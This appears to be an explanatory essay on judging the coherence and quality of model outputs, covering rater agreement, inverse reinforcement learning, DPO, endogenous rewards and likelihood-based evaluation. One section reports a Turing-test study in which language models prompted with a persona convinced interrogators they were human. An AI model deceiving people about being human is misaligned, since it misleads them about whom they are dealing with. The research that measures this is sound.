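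Agreement was also low for *Frankentext* (2025), in which a model stitched random fragments of text into stories. Three people judged whether each of 30 stories was coherent, and their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.19. These stories are an unusually hard case, because the method practically guarantees some awkward joins. A detailed scoring guide doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* that people who grade students' writing are prone to bias, fatigue and inconsistency, especially when the guide is more fine-grained and there are many texts to grade.

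Other groups of raters have agreed much more closely. For *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three people rated the coherence of 80 single sentences, with an ICC of 0.86. Raters have less to weigh up in a single sentence than in an essay, where they must decide, for example, whether a weak ending matters more than a confusing start. In *RAVEL* (2026), pairs of writing experts scored the overall quality of texts by language models and reached a kappa of 0.71, but this doesn't show that they agreed about coherence. Each expert also scored all nine texts written to the same instruction, so the purpose was clear and they could compare the texts with each other.

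Practice with the task can also help raters agree. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports that alpha across several qualities of product-review summaries rose from 0.70 in the first round of rating to 0.86 in the second. Coherence was one of the qualities with lower agreement in the first round, which the paper attributes to subjective judgements of the narrative.

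Raters may agree closely without having applied the definition they were given. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study in which people rated the coherence of models' moral reasoning. One type of text kept to a single ethical theory, and the other two switched between several. The rating form listed consistency of theory as its first criterion, yet the average ratings for the three types were 81.2, 81.3 and 81.2. An AI model that rated 36 of the texts gave the consistent ones 92.0 on average and the other two types 64.7 and 60.4. The human raters may have read carelessly. But annotators also considered 94.4 per cent of the switches justified, so perhaps they saw nothing incoherent in looking at a dilemma from two sides.

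AI raters don't always detect incoherence either. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), six models rated coherent stories and deliberately incoherent ones on a seven-point scale. For four models, the average ratings of the two groups differed by less than a point. For the best, Llama 3.1-70B, they differed by 1.66 points. The models' internal activity distinguished the stories better than their ratings did. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

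### Coherent or human-like?

In many experiments, people have judged whether a text reads as if a person wrote it, which sounds similar to judging whether it is coherent. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed 780 untrained people five passages each, some by human writers and some by a model. Participants identified the source correctly 57.9 per cent of the time when the model was GPT-2, from 2019, but 49.9 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, when it was GPT-3, from 2020.

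Participants also barely agreed with one another, with alphas of 0.05 or less for the GPT-3 passages. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer and others as a sign of a machine, and participants also cited formality and clarity as evidence for both. Nearly half of the reasons the researchers classified concerned form, such as grammar and style, and only a quarter concerned content. Brief training raised accuracy to 55 per cent at best.

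That experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but judging who wrote a text is still difficult. When annotators assessed Hindi texts for *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), their agreement on whether a person or a model had written them was 0.54 (kappa), and their agreement on whether the texts were factually accurate was 0.78 (alpha).

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that being human-like and being coherent are different. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. In Jones and Bergen's version, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and analysed 1,023 games.

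Some models received a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and supplied some background information. Others also received the persona of a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who is interested in internet culture, usually answers in fewer than five words, leaves out full stops and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. The table shows how often interrogators chose the program as the human.

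| Program | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A result of 50 per cent would mean that interrogators could not tell the program from the person. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50 per cent in both groups, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. The same model scored about half as high with the minimal prompt. Nobody rated the conversations for coherence, but an instruction to write very short messages without punctuation seems unlikely to have doubled their coherence. The persona more likely hid the style that chatbots acquire in their later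 tuning.

The interrogators' stated reasons fit this explanation. The most common was linguistic style, including typing errors, which they mentioned in 27 per cent of cases. Their verdicts were also more accurate than usual when they judged a witness to be human because it did not know something. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows fixed rules, did slightly better than GPT-4o, partly because some people thought an AI would never be so rude. A program can therefore seem more human by being worse at what readers usually want from a text.

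Jones and Bergen point out that superficial tricks can't fully explain GPT-4.5's success, since it had to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. That probably requires some coherence, at least against an attentive interrogator, but more coherence doesn't always help, because people don't normally answer every question in well-organised paragraphs, and a model that does is easy to identify.

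In other kinds of writing, text that is more human may also be more coherent. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) discusses a comparison in which human-written stories scored higher than models' stories on an automatic measure of narrative coherence. The human stories were also less predictable to language models. Human writing includes both good stories and forum posts, so whether a model that imitates people writes coherently depends on which people it imitates.

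Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching existing text. If people wrote that text, the objective favors output with the same distribution as their writing, including its typing errors and digressions. It favors coherence to the extent that the writers were coherent.

### The part of coherence that readers share

Lai and Tetreault examined forum posts and emails that all three experts had rated the same. The coherent ones kept to a clear topic and presented their points in a logical order. They also contained more connectives, as one would expect if ties are usually a by-product of coherence. The incoherent ones read like a stream of consciousness or a list of unconnected points, and the forum posts among them often wandered off the subject without returning to it. Raters come close to sharing a standard on these faults, at least if they are experienced and share a language. The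 high agreement on single sentences suggests that they also share a standard for whether a sentence makes sense. They probably agree that plain contradictions are faults too, although a determined reader can explain away even a contradiction like a vegetarian's cheeseburger.

Readers differ more over how much a writer should spell out, which details are unnecessary and how serious a fault is for the text as a whole. Shaib and colleagues' editors found many of the same weak passages but disagreed about which texts were bad overall, with kappas between −0.12 and 0.11. Averaging many ratings cancels out some of these differences. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025), for example, tests programs on the consensus ratings from Lai and Tetreault's collection. But an average doesn't help when all the raters lack something the intended reader knows,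 as with the email about the alibi.

Researchers can also raise agreement by giving raters the context and telling them exactly what to look for. This makes the target more definite, but it also means that the people who write the instructions decide part of what counts as coherent. If a model seldom contradicts itself or drifts off topic, most of the remaining differences between its answers will be ones that readers disagree about.

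## Can a preference be read off a model trained only to imitate?

A trained text model gives every possible answer to a prompt a probability, so we can always rank two answers by likelihood, even when readers disagree about which is better. To treat this ranking as a human preference, we have to assume something about how the people who wrote the training text chose their words. The usual assumption is that people choose better outputs more often, but not always:

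p(output | prompt) = exp(r(output) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here r is the reward that the chooser attaches to an output. β is a positive number that describes how random the choices are: if it is small, people nearly always choose the best output, and if it is large, they choose almost at random. Z is the sum of exp(r ÷ β) over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only two outputs and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Taking logarithms gives

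r(output) = β log p(output | prompt) + β log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Cross-entropy training fits p, so if the assumption about choices is correct, it also fits the reward, up to a constant for each prompt and the choice of β.

If the words A, B and C again have shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and β = 1, A's reward exceeds B's by 1.25 and B's exceeds C's by 0.69. The formula also predicts that 78 per cent of people would choose A if C became unavailable.

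### From behaviour to reward

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the costs behind an optimal controller could be recovered from its behaviour. Behaviour reveals very little about the reward if the chooser always takes the best action. For example, a reward that is the same for every action makes any behaviour optimal, so no observed behaviour can rule it out.

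Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, instead applies the exponential formula above to whole sequences of actions. Because people sometimes choose worse options, we can infer how much worse those options are from how often people choose them. The name comes from an equivalent description, in which the chooser maximises expected reward plus β times the entropy of the choices.

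*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) links this method to image generation. An energy-based model gives each output a number called its energy and a probability proportional to exp(−energy), so with β = 1 the energy is minus the reward. The paper proves that one form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to a GAN whose discriminator also receives the generator's probability of producing each output.

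That extra input matters because an ordinary discriminator's best score depends on both how often an output appears in the data and how often the generator produces it. In the earlier example, the generator produced A 98 per cent of the time, and the best discriminator gave A a 42 per cent chance of being real, which is odds of 0.71 to 1. Multiplying these odds by the generator's 0.98 gives 0.70, A's share of the data, and the logarithm of that share is A's reward up to a constant. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) compares real images to an expert's behaviour, the discriminator to the reward, and the generator to a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. But a standard GAN doesn't compute the generator's probabilities, so we can't use this calculation to separate out the reward.

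*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, applies similar algebra to the tuning of text models. Its subtitle is *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Preference tuning starts from a reference model and, because of the KL penalty, ideally multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r ÷ β) before rescaling. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, we can solve this for the reward:

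r(answer) = β log (tuned probability ÷ reference probability) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so Z, which is the same for both answers, cancels. DPO can therefore train the text model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. If tuning doubles one answer's probability and halves another's, their rewards differ by β log 4. With β = 1, the formula gives the first answer an 80 per cent chance of being chosen.

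However, this reward comes from the comparisons. Before tuning, every answer's probability equals its reference probability, so every answer has the same reward. To rank answers with a model trained only to imitate, we have to remove the reference model from the formula, which amounts to assuming that people with no preferences would produce every possible string of tokens equally often.

### A reward in the logits

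Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that next-token training alone produces a usable reward model. They treat writing as a series of decisions. At each step the writer sees the prompt and the text so far, chooses a token, and adds it to the text. For every token in its vocabulary, the network computes a raw score called a logit, then turns the logits into probabilities:

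p(token | text) = exp(logit ÷ β) ÷ sum of exp(logit ÷ β) over all tokens

In reinforcement learning, the action value Q of a token is its immediate reward plus everything the chooser can expect afterwards. A maximum-entropy chooser turns Q into token probabilities with the same formula that the network applies to its logits. Li and colleagues showed that next-token training has the same objective as an existing method of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the action values that best explain a fixed set of examples. A trained model's logits are therefore a solution for Q.

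The value V of a text is β times the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q ÷ β) over all next tokens. It represents what the chooser can expect from that point on. To find a token's own reward, subtract the value of the text it leads to:

r(token) = Q(text, token) − V(text + token)

= β log p(token | text) + V(text) − V(text + token)

Li and colleagues call this the endogenous reward. Their first theorem bounds the error when this reward is used to predict people's comparisons. The theorem assumes that writers choose exactly like a maximum-entropy chooser with some true reward, and that comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same reward. Under these assumptions, the predicted probability that people choose one answer over another is wrong by at most βHε ÷ 2, where H is the length of the answers in tokens and ε is the model's largest error in any token's log-probability.

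This guarantee is weak in practice. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the limit is informative only when it is below 1. With β = 1 and answers of 100 tokens, that requires ε to be below 0.02. Giving a token a probability of one in a million when the right figure is one in a billion is an error of 6.9, and training does little to correct errors on tokens that rare. The assumption about writers is also demanding. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as treating the training data as near-optimal demonstrations by experts, a description that many forum posts do not fit.

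### Adding up the token rewards

A small example shows what the endogenous reward measures. The prompt is "How was the trip?", and every answer has two words, each one token. Writers begin with "Quite" 60 per cent of the time and "Very" 40 per cent. After "Quite" they write "pleasant" or "dull" equally often, and after "Very" they write "pleasant" 80 per cent of the time. Let β = 1, and suppose the network's logits give the prompt a value of 2, the prompt plus "Quite" a value of 1 and the prompt plus "Very" a value of 0. The value after the second word is 0 because the answer ends there.

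The reward for "Quite" is then log 0.6 + 2 − 1, or 0.49. The other rewards work the same way.

| Answer | Probability | Reward for first word | Reward for second word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very pleasant | 32% | 1.08 | −0.22 | 0.86 |
| Quite pleasant | 30% | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Quite dull | 30% | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Very dull | 8% | 1.08 | −1.61 | −0.53 |

Every total is the logarithm of the answer's probability plus 2. This is no accident. Each token's reward adds the value of the text before it and subtracts the value of the text after it, so in a sum over the whole answer all the values between the prompt and the end cancel. Mathematicians call this telescoping. The result is

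total reward = β log p(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

The endogenous reward therefore ranks complete answers to one prompt by likelihood alone, and has the same weaknesses as likelihood. A 20-token answer with a probability of 50 per cent per token scores −13.9 plus the constant, while a 40-token answer with 60 per cent per token scores −20.4 plus the same constant. With β = 1, Bradley–Terry then implies that people would choose the shorter answer 99.9 per cent of the time, regardless of what the two answers are about.

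Li and colleagues' second theorem compares limits on how much true reward a model can lose. For a model that imitates text, the limit grows with the square of the answer's length, because one odd token can lead it into a passage unlike its training data, where further errors are more likely. For a model trained to maximise the endogenous reward, the limit grows only in proportion to the length. These are upper limits, so the second model need not do better in any particular case.

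The theorem also maximises the reward without the entropy bonus. Since the total reward is the log-likelihood plus a constant, the resulting model would always output the mode. If the theorem's assumption holds, this is ideal because the most frequent answer is the best one, but people's ratings of highly probable text give reason to doubt that assumption.

### How well the reward predicts people's choices

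Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, a set of paired answers in which one answer in each pair is labelled as better. They compared it with reward models trained on preference data and with methods that prompt a text model to judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method ranked correctly. The overall figure is the average over easy, normal and hard pairs.

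| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward (trained) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (trained) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Generative Verifier (asks a model) | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward matches the trained reward models overall because it does so well on chat. On hard pairs it does no better than guessing. But this is not a test of pure imitation, because the logits came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. Some of the preference that Li and colleagues recovered may have come from that tuning.

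The benchmark score also differs from plain likelihood because Li and colleagues weighted the rewards by position. They multiplied the first token's reward by 1, the second's by 0.93, the third's by 0.93² and so on, down to a minimum of 0.03 from the 50th token onwards. The score therefore depends mostly on how an answer begins. With unequal weights the rewards no longer telescope, so the score also depends on the values V, which the training loss does not determine. Adding the same number to every logit at one position raises V there by that number without changing any probability.

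In the trip example, this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second network assigns the same probabilities but gives the text after "Very" a value of 3 instead of 0. The total for "Very pleasant" is still 0.86, but it is now the sum of −1.92 and 2.78. If we weight the second word by 0.93, "Very pleasant" scores 0.88 with the original network and 0.67 with the new one, while "Quite pleasant" scores 0.77 with both. The weighted reward therefore reverses the ranking even though the two networks have identical likelihoods and losses.

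In another experiment, Li and colleagues placed different instructions before the same answers. With an instruction suited to academic readers, the labelled answer received the higher reward in 76.9 per cent of academic pairs and 52.6 per cent of entertainment pairs. With an instruction for entertainment, the figures were 30.4 and 72.1 per cent. A text model predicts what people write in many situations, and the prompt determines which of these predictions we read as a reward, so the model evidently doesn't contain one fixed ranking of answers.

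They also used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been tuned to follow instructions. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 per cent without training on correct answers or human ratings. This shows that likelihood contains useful information about which solutions are right, at least in mathematics, where many people have written out correct ones. In the example Li and colleagues print, the original model digresses into Python code, while the retrained model gives a concise solution.

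Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, object that endogenous rewards "prioritize statistical likelihood over logical truth". They report that training on the endogenous reward raised a 72-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.2 to 53.9 per cent, while their own method raised it to 65.2 per cent. Their method makes several changes at once. One is to discard sampled solutions whose final answers fail a check, which uses information that likelihood doesn't provide.

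### A reward for every behaviour

The algebra produces a reward for any behaviour, so finding one is not surprising. Cao and colleagues prove that if a policy gives every action some positive probability, then for any choice of values V, exactly one reward function makes the policy optimal for a maximum-entropy chooser. For a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, the reward for a six would be higher than for a one, and the die's rolls would count as optimal choices. If a text model's reward is no more than this, calling it a preference adds no information beyond the model's probabilities.

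*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a different reward from the same training objective. It treats each token as a complete episode of reinforcement learning and shows that cross-entropy training is equivalent to giving a reward of 1 ÷ p to the token the writer used, where p is the model's current probability for that token, and 0 to every other token. When a model matches the shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, A receives a reward of 1.43 in the 70 per cent of cases where it occurs, and C receives 10 in the 10 per cent where it occurs. The average reward is 1 for A, B and C alike. On this reading, a perfectly trained model would gain no average reward by favouring one word over another, much as a GAN's best discriminator eventually gives every picture the same score.

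Both derivations are mathematically correct, but they answer different questions. Wu and colleagues ask what changes the model's settings during training, while Li and colleagues ask what reward would explain the writers' choices. Only that reward could be a human preference, and whether it is one depends on whether the exponential formula describes how people choose.

The best reply to the charge of emptiness is that we can test whether a reward predicts people's choices. Cao and colleagues note that people often infer a reward to predict behavior when circumstances change. A reward for writers implies what they would choose from a shorter list, or which of two answers they would pick if asked, whereas a reward for the die makes no such predictions. The RM-Bench results are evidence of this sort, although the model's earlier tuning makes them hard to interpret.

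The formula can also fail such a test. Suppose half of the writers answer a question with "no", a quarter with "yes" and a quarter with "yeah". The reward for "no" is then 0.69 higher than for "yes". If "yeah" became unavailable, the formula predicts that two thirds of people would write "no". But the people who would have written "yeah" would surely write "yes" instead, so "yes" and "no" would be equally common. Likelihood divides support for a meaning among its different wordings, so a popular opinion that can be worded in many ways can receive a low reward for each one.

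### Many rewards for the same text

Even if the exponential formula is right, the training text only partly determines the token rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that any value can be assigned to each state and some set of rewards will still fit the observed choices. They show that the rewards can be determined, apart from a constant, by observing the same chooser in sufficiently different environments or with two different rates of discounting future rewards. Ordinary text offers no obvious equivalent, since adding a given token to a given passage always produces the same longer passage.

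This ambiguity is mostly harmless for complete answers. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) finds that the token rewards are unique only up to "potential-based shaping", which means adding a number for the text before each token and subtracting another for the text after it. These numbers also telescope when the rewards are summed, so they can't change the ranking of complete answers to the same prompt. They matter if we want to know which word made an answer good, or if we weight tokens unequally.

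Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that the endogenous reward is unique. They assume that a maximum-entropy chooser produced the text and that the reward is a weighted sum of features. They believe the values V are fixed because the network must turn its logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Their argument also relies on selecting the reward with the smallest norm among those that fit the data.

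The step about probabilities doesn't work because the two networks in the trip example both have probabilities that add up to 1, yet their values differ. *From r to Q* (2024) proves that in text generation each set of optimal action values corresponds to exactly one reward function, but the probabilities don't determine which set of action values to use. Selecting the smallest reward gives a single answer only because we have adopted a rule for choosing one. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is more explicit about this choice. It describes the whole class of rewards that fit a policy, then uses a least-squares rule to define one of them as "canonical". Such a rule is useful for calculation but isn't evidence about what the writers wanted.

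The difficulty is more serious if we don't know how people's choices depend on their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including their biases and mistakes. The exponential formula is one possible planner. If we allow others, any reward fits any behaviour. By their argument, the posts on a forum are consistent with writers who were perfectly rational and wanted exactly the posts they wrote. They are also consistent with writers who wanted nothing and wrote those posts regardless, or who hated every post and always chose the worst one available.

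Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, and show that this rule doesn't help here. Each of these strange explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. They argue informally that a realistic explanation is longer, because it also has to describe human irrationality in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also show that reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to a program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a preference from its opposite. More data wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes perfect knowledge of how the person behaves.

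Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer preferences from behavior, we need "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, which observation alone can't supply. There is still some hope, because people often agree about one another's motives and so must already share many such assumptions, for example that novelists are not trying to write the worst possible sentence.

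But reading a reward from likelihood requires a much stronger assumption. If the members of a forum write "could of" more often than "could have", the exponential formula gives "could of" the higher reward, as if the members preferred it. A teacher would say that the members wanted to write correctly and made a mistake. Both explanations fit the same counts, so even predicting the forum's text perfectly wouldn't show which is right.

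### Words and meanings

Likelihood might still be a good practical measure of preference. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar measure in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They trained two kinds of reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same text models. The implicit model uses DPO's formula, so its reward depends on the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The explicit model calculates the reward from the network's hidden representation, the list of numbers it computes to summarise the text.

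In a controlled experiment, researchers used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, which they labelled as better, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2 per cent of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had led them to favour the wrong meaning when the wording was new.

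This happens because raising the probability of one token lowers the probabilities of others in the same position, including its synonyms. The researchers also ran larger tests on six models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in percentages.

| Comparisons used in training | Test answers | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
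| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | New maths answers | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths answers from another source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit models did worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. They did better on maths and code after training on chat, for reasons that Razin and colleagues leave open.

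Implicit models can evidently recognise good answers without being able to write them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the task is to find a route through a set of linked points that visits each point once and returns to the start. The implicit models recognised correct routes 99.3 per cent of the time but never produced one. This counts against the explanation that the gap between the two kinds of model arises because implicit models have the harder task of both writing and recognising good answers. The gap also remained when the researchers removed the reference model from the formula, which leaves plain log-likelihood.

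All of these models learned from people's comparisons, so the experiments don't directly test a model trained only to imitate. If anything, that model should be at a disadvantage, since it has no data on which answers people prefer. But the explicit models succeeded because their hidden representations, which come largely from next-token training, already put answers with similar meanings close together. Imitation may therefore give a network much of what it needs to represent a preference, even if its probabilities are a poor measure of that preference. The network would still need human comparisons to learn which meanings people prefer.

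### Whose preference would it be?

If we accept the exponential formula, the preference it recovers from text is that of the writers, because they chose the words. A fraudulent email is worded to get the recipient's bank details, so the reward that best explains its wording is the fraudster's. The recipient would rather not have received it. Other writers want to finish quickly, reach a word count or win an argument. Some do want to please their readers, and a novelist who revises a chapter for a year probably brings the writer's and readers' preferences close together. Experts rated nearly half of the forum posts in Lai and Tetreault's collection as low in coherence, though the writers had been content to post them.

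The training text also combines the choices of many writers, and the result may not describe any of them. Suppose half of all writers choose X 65 per cent of the time, Y 5 per cent and Z 30 per cent, while the other half choose X 5 per cent of the time, Y 65 per cent and Z 30 per cent. A model trained on equal amounts of text from both groups learns 35, 35 and 30 per cent, so Z gets the lowest recovered reward. But Z is everyone's second choice, and with β = 1, the average of the two groups' rewards is 0.51 higher for Z than for X or Y. Training also weights people by how much they write, so someone who posts a thousand times has a thousand times the influence of someone who posts once, and people who only read have none.

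For photographs, the choosers are the people who decide what to shoot and which pictures to keep. The probability of a photograph is a product of two factors, as before, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(photograph) = log P(someone takes and keeps this shot) + log P(these pixels | this shot)

Physics mostly determines the second term, so only the first could reflect anyone's preference, and that preference is the photographer's rather than the viewer's. Yet the second term can easily affect the ranking more. If one subject is a billion times rarer than another, the first term differs by about 21 nats. If a camera adds independent Gaussian noise to each of a million pixels, the second term typically differs by hundreds of nats between two shots of the same scene. A ranking of photographs by exact likelihood would then depend far more on the noise than on what the photographer wanted to show.

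## Does a better training score mean output that people find better?

Camera noise can outweigh everything else in the likelihood of a single photograph, but the training objective averages over a whole collection. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives a simple reason to doubt that people will like a model's output better when its average loss is lower.

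Take a model p that predicts images extremely well and a useless model q that produces only random noise. Now build a generator that uses p for 1 per cent of its pictures and q for the other 99 per cent. The probability it gives to an image x is

0.01 × p(x) + 0.99 × q(x)

which is never less than 0.01 × p(x). Its log-likelihood is therefore at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, below that of p. Theis and colleagues, who credit the argument to van den Oord and Dambre, apply it to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures 32 pixels square. On these pictures, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. The mixture could easily score better than a rival that draws recognisable animals, even though 99 of every 100 pictures it produces are static.

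A model can also produce good pictures and score poorly. A program that stores the training images and outputs one at random, with invisible noise added, produces convincing photographs. But it gives almost no probability to a photograph it hasn't stored. Suppose the nearest stored picture differs from a new one by 30 brightness levels out of 255 in every colour value, and the added noise is about one level. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so the mismatch lowers the new picture's log-probability by about 3,072 × 30² ÷ 2, or 1.4 million nats. If this program's output replaces the static in the mixture, 99 per cent of the pictures look real and the score is still within 4.61 nats of p's.

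The mixture is an artificial case, and likelihood may match human judgment more closely in ordinary models. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Gerhard and colleagues in which models with higher likelihoods produced pictures that fooled people more often. However, the pictures were small patches, and all the models had the same kind of training objective. The correlation could disappear among models with different objectives.

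The argument is also weaker for a text generator that answers prompts. Theis and colleagues point out that the mixture would still fill in the missing part of a picture well, because the visible part would almost certainly have come from p. A text prompt works the same way. If p gives each word of a ten-word prompt a probability ten times higher than q does, the odds that p produced the prompt are about 100 million to one, even though they started at 99 to one against p. The mixture would then continue the prompt almost exactly as p would. A caption doesn't help an image generator in this way if it is only an instruction that p and q both receive.

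### Serious faults that cost little

The same arithmetic applies to less extreme faults. Suppose a fraction f of a model's pictures has a fault that never occurs in the data, and the model is otherwise perfect. The model then gives every real image 1 − f times its true probability, which adds −log(1 − f) nats to the average loss. When f is 99 per cent, the increase is 4.61 nats, the same as for the mixture. If a generator draws a sixth finger on one hand in ten, the fault adds only 0.11 nats per photograph of a hand.

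By comparison, invisible detail takes a great many bits to store. Ho and colleagues calculated how many bits their diffusion model needed to store CIFAR-10 pictures exactly. It needed 1.78 bits per colour value to get within a typical error of about one brightness level in 255, which nobody can see, and another 1.97 bits to remove that error. Over a whole picture, those 1.97 bits per value add up to roughly 4,200 nats.

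Text has the same problem on a smaller scale. A model that splits its probability equally between the right year and a wrong one has a loss of 0.69 nats when the writer gives the right year. It has the same loss if it splits its probability equally between "big" and "large" and the writer uses one of them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, object that maximum likelihood doesn't distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between synonyms.

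These differences matter because real models are imperfect. With a flexible enough model and unlimited data, likelihood and the usual alternatives all lead to the data distribution. Theis and colleagues show how the results differ when the model is too simple, by fitting a single round cloud of points to data that form several clusters. Maximising likelihood stretches the cloud over all the clusters and the empty space between them, so the model produces many points unlike any in the data. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the GAN objective, fits the cloud tightly around one cluster and ignores the rest. A user who needs one convincing picture would probably choose the tight fit, but an engineer who wants to compress every picture in the collection would need the model that covers all the clusters.

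### Weighting errors by what people notice

Developers of image generators can change how much each error counts. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights from their loss and got better pictures. The likelihood bound puts heavy weight on the lowest noise levels, where the network only removes faint grain. Without those weights, more of the training effort goes to higher noise levels, where the network has to determine what the picture shows. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022) went further in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*. They examined which image features survive at each noise level and reduced the weight of levels where only imperceptible detail remains to be cleaned up.

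Such weights would make no difference with a perfect network, because the estimate with the smallest squared error at each noise level is the same average whatever weight the level has. A real network can't get every level right, and the weights influence where its mistakes fall.

A perceptual loss instead changes what counts as an error. Comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor guide to how alike they look. When Theis and colleagues shifted CIFAR-10 images by two pixels, a barely visible change, the closest training image by pixel distance could be a different picture. LPIPS, the perceptual measure that some recent generators add to flow matching, compares a neural network's internal activations on two images. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS. The researchers showed people a small image and two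 distorted copies, asked which copy was closer to the original, and then fitted the weights of the activations to the answers.

Perceptual losses can also affect a generator before its main training begins. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2022) first trained a network to compress images, using a perceptual loss as part of the objective, and then trained a diffusion model on the compressed versions. Compression had already removed much of the detail people can't see, so the diffusion model didn't have to learn it.

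The human judgement in this objective is about similarity. Someone who finds a photograph ugly can still say which of two copies is closer to it. LPIPS contains information about which departures from a photograph people will notice, but almost none about which photographs they would rather look at. The weights on noise levels contain even less, because they come from developers' decisions about which details matter. Both methods fit the design sense of "encoding a preference", since developers adopt them to get better-looking pictures. They also rank a model's errors more like people would. But the standard is still the photographs in the collection, whether or not anyone likes them.

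### Predicting text and helping a user

Developers of text models have said explicitly that their training objective differs from what users want. Stiennon and colleagues say that maximising the likelihood of human-written text is not the same as producing output that people judge to be good. They add that likelihood training gives probability to all the human examples, including poor ones. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues likewise say that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

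"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" suggests that better text prediction does not guarantee output that people prefer. Raters preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on human examples and comparisons to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, although larger models of this kind are normally better at predicting text. GPT-3 had learned to continue web pages, where a question is often followed by another question, so it could respond to a user's question with more questions instead of an answer.

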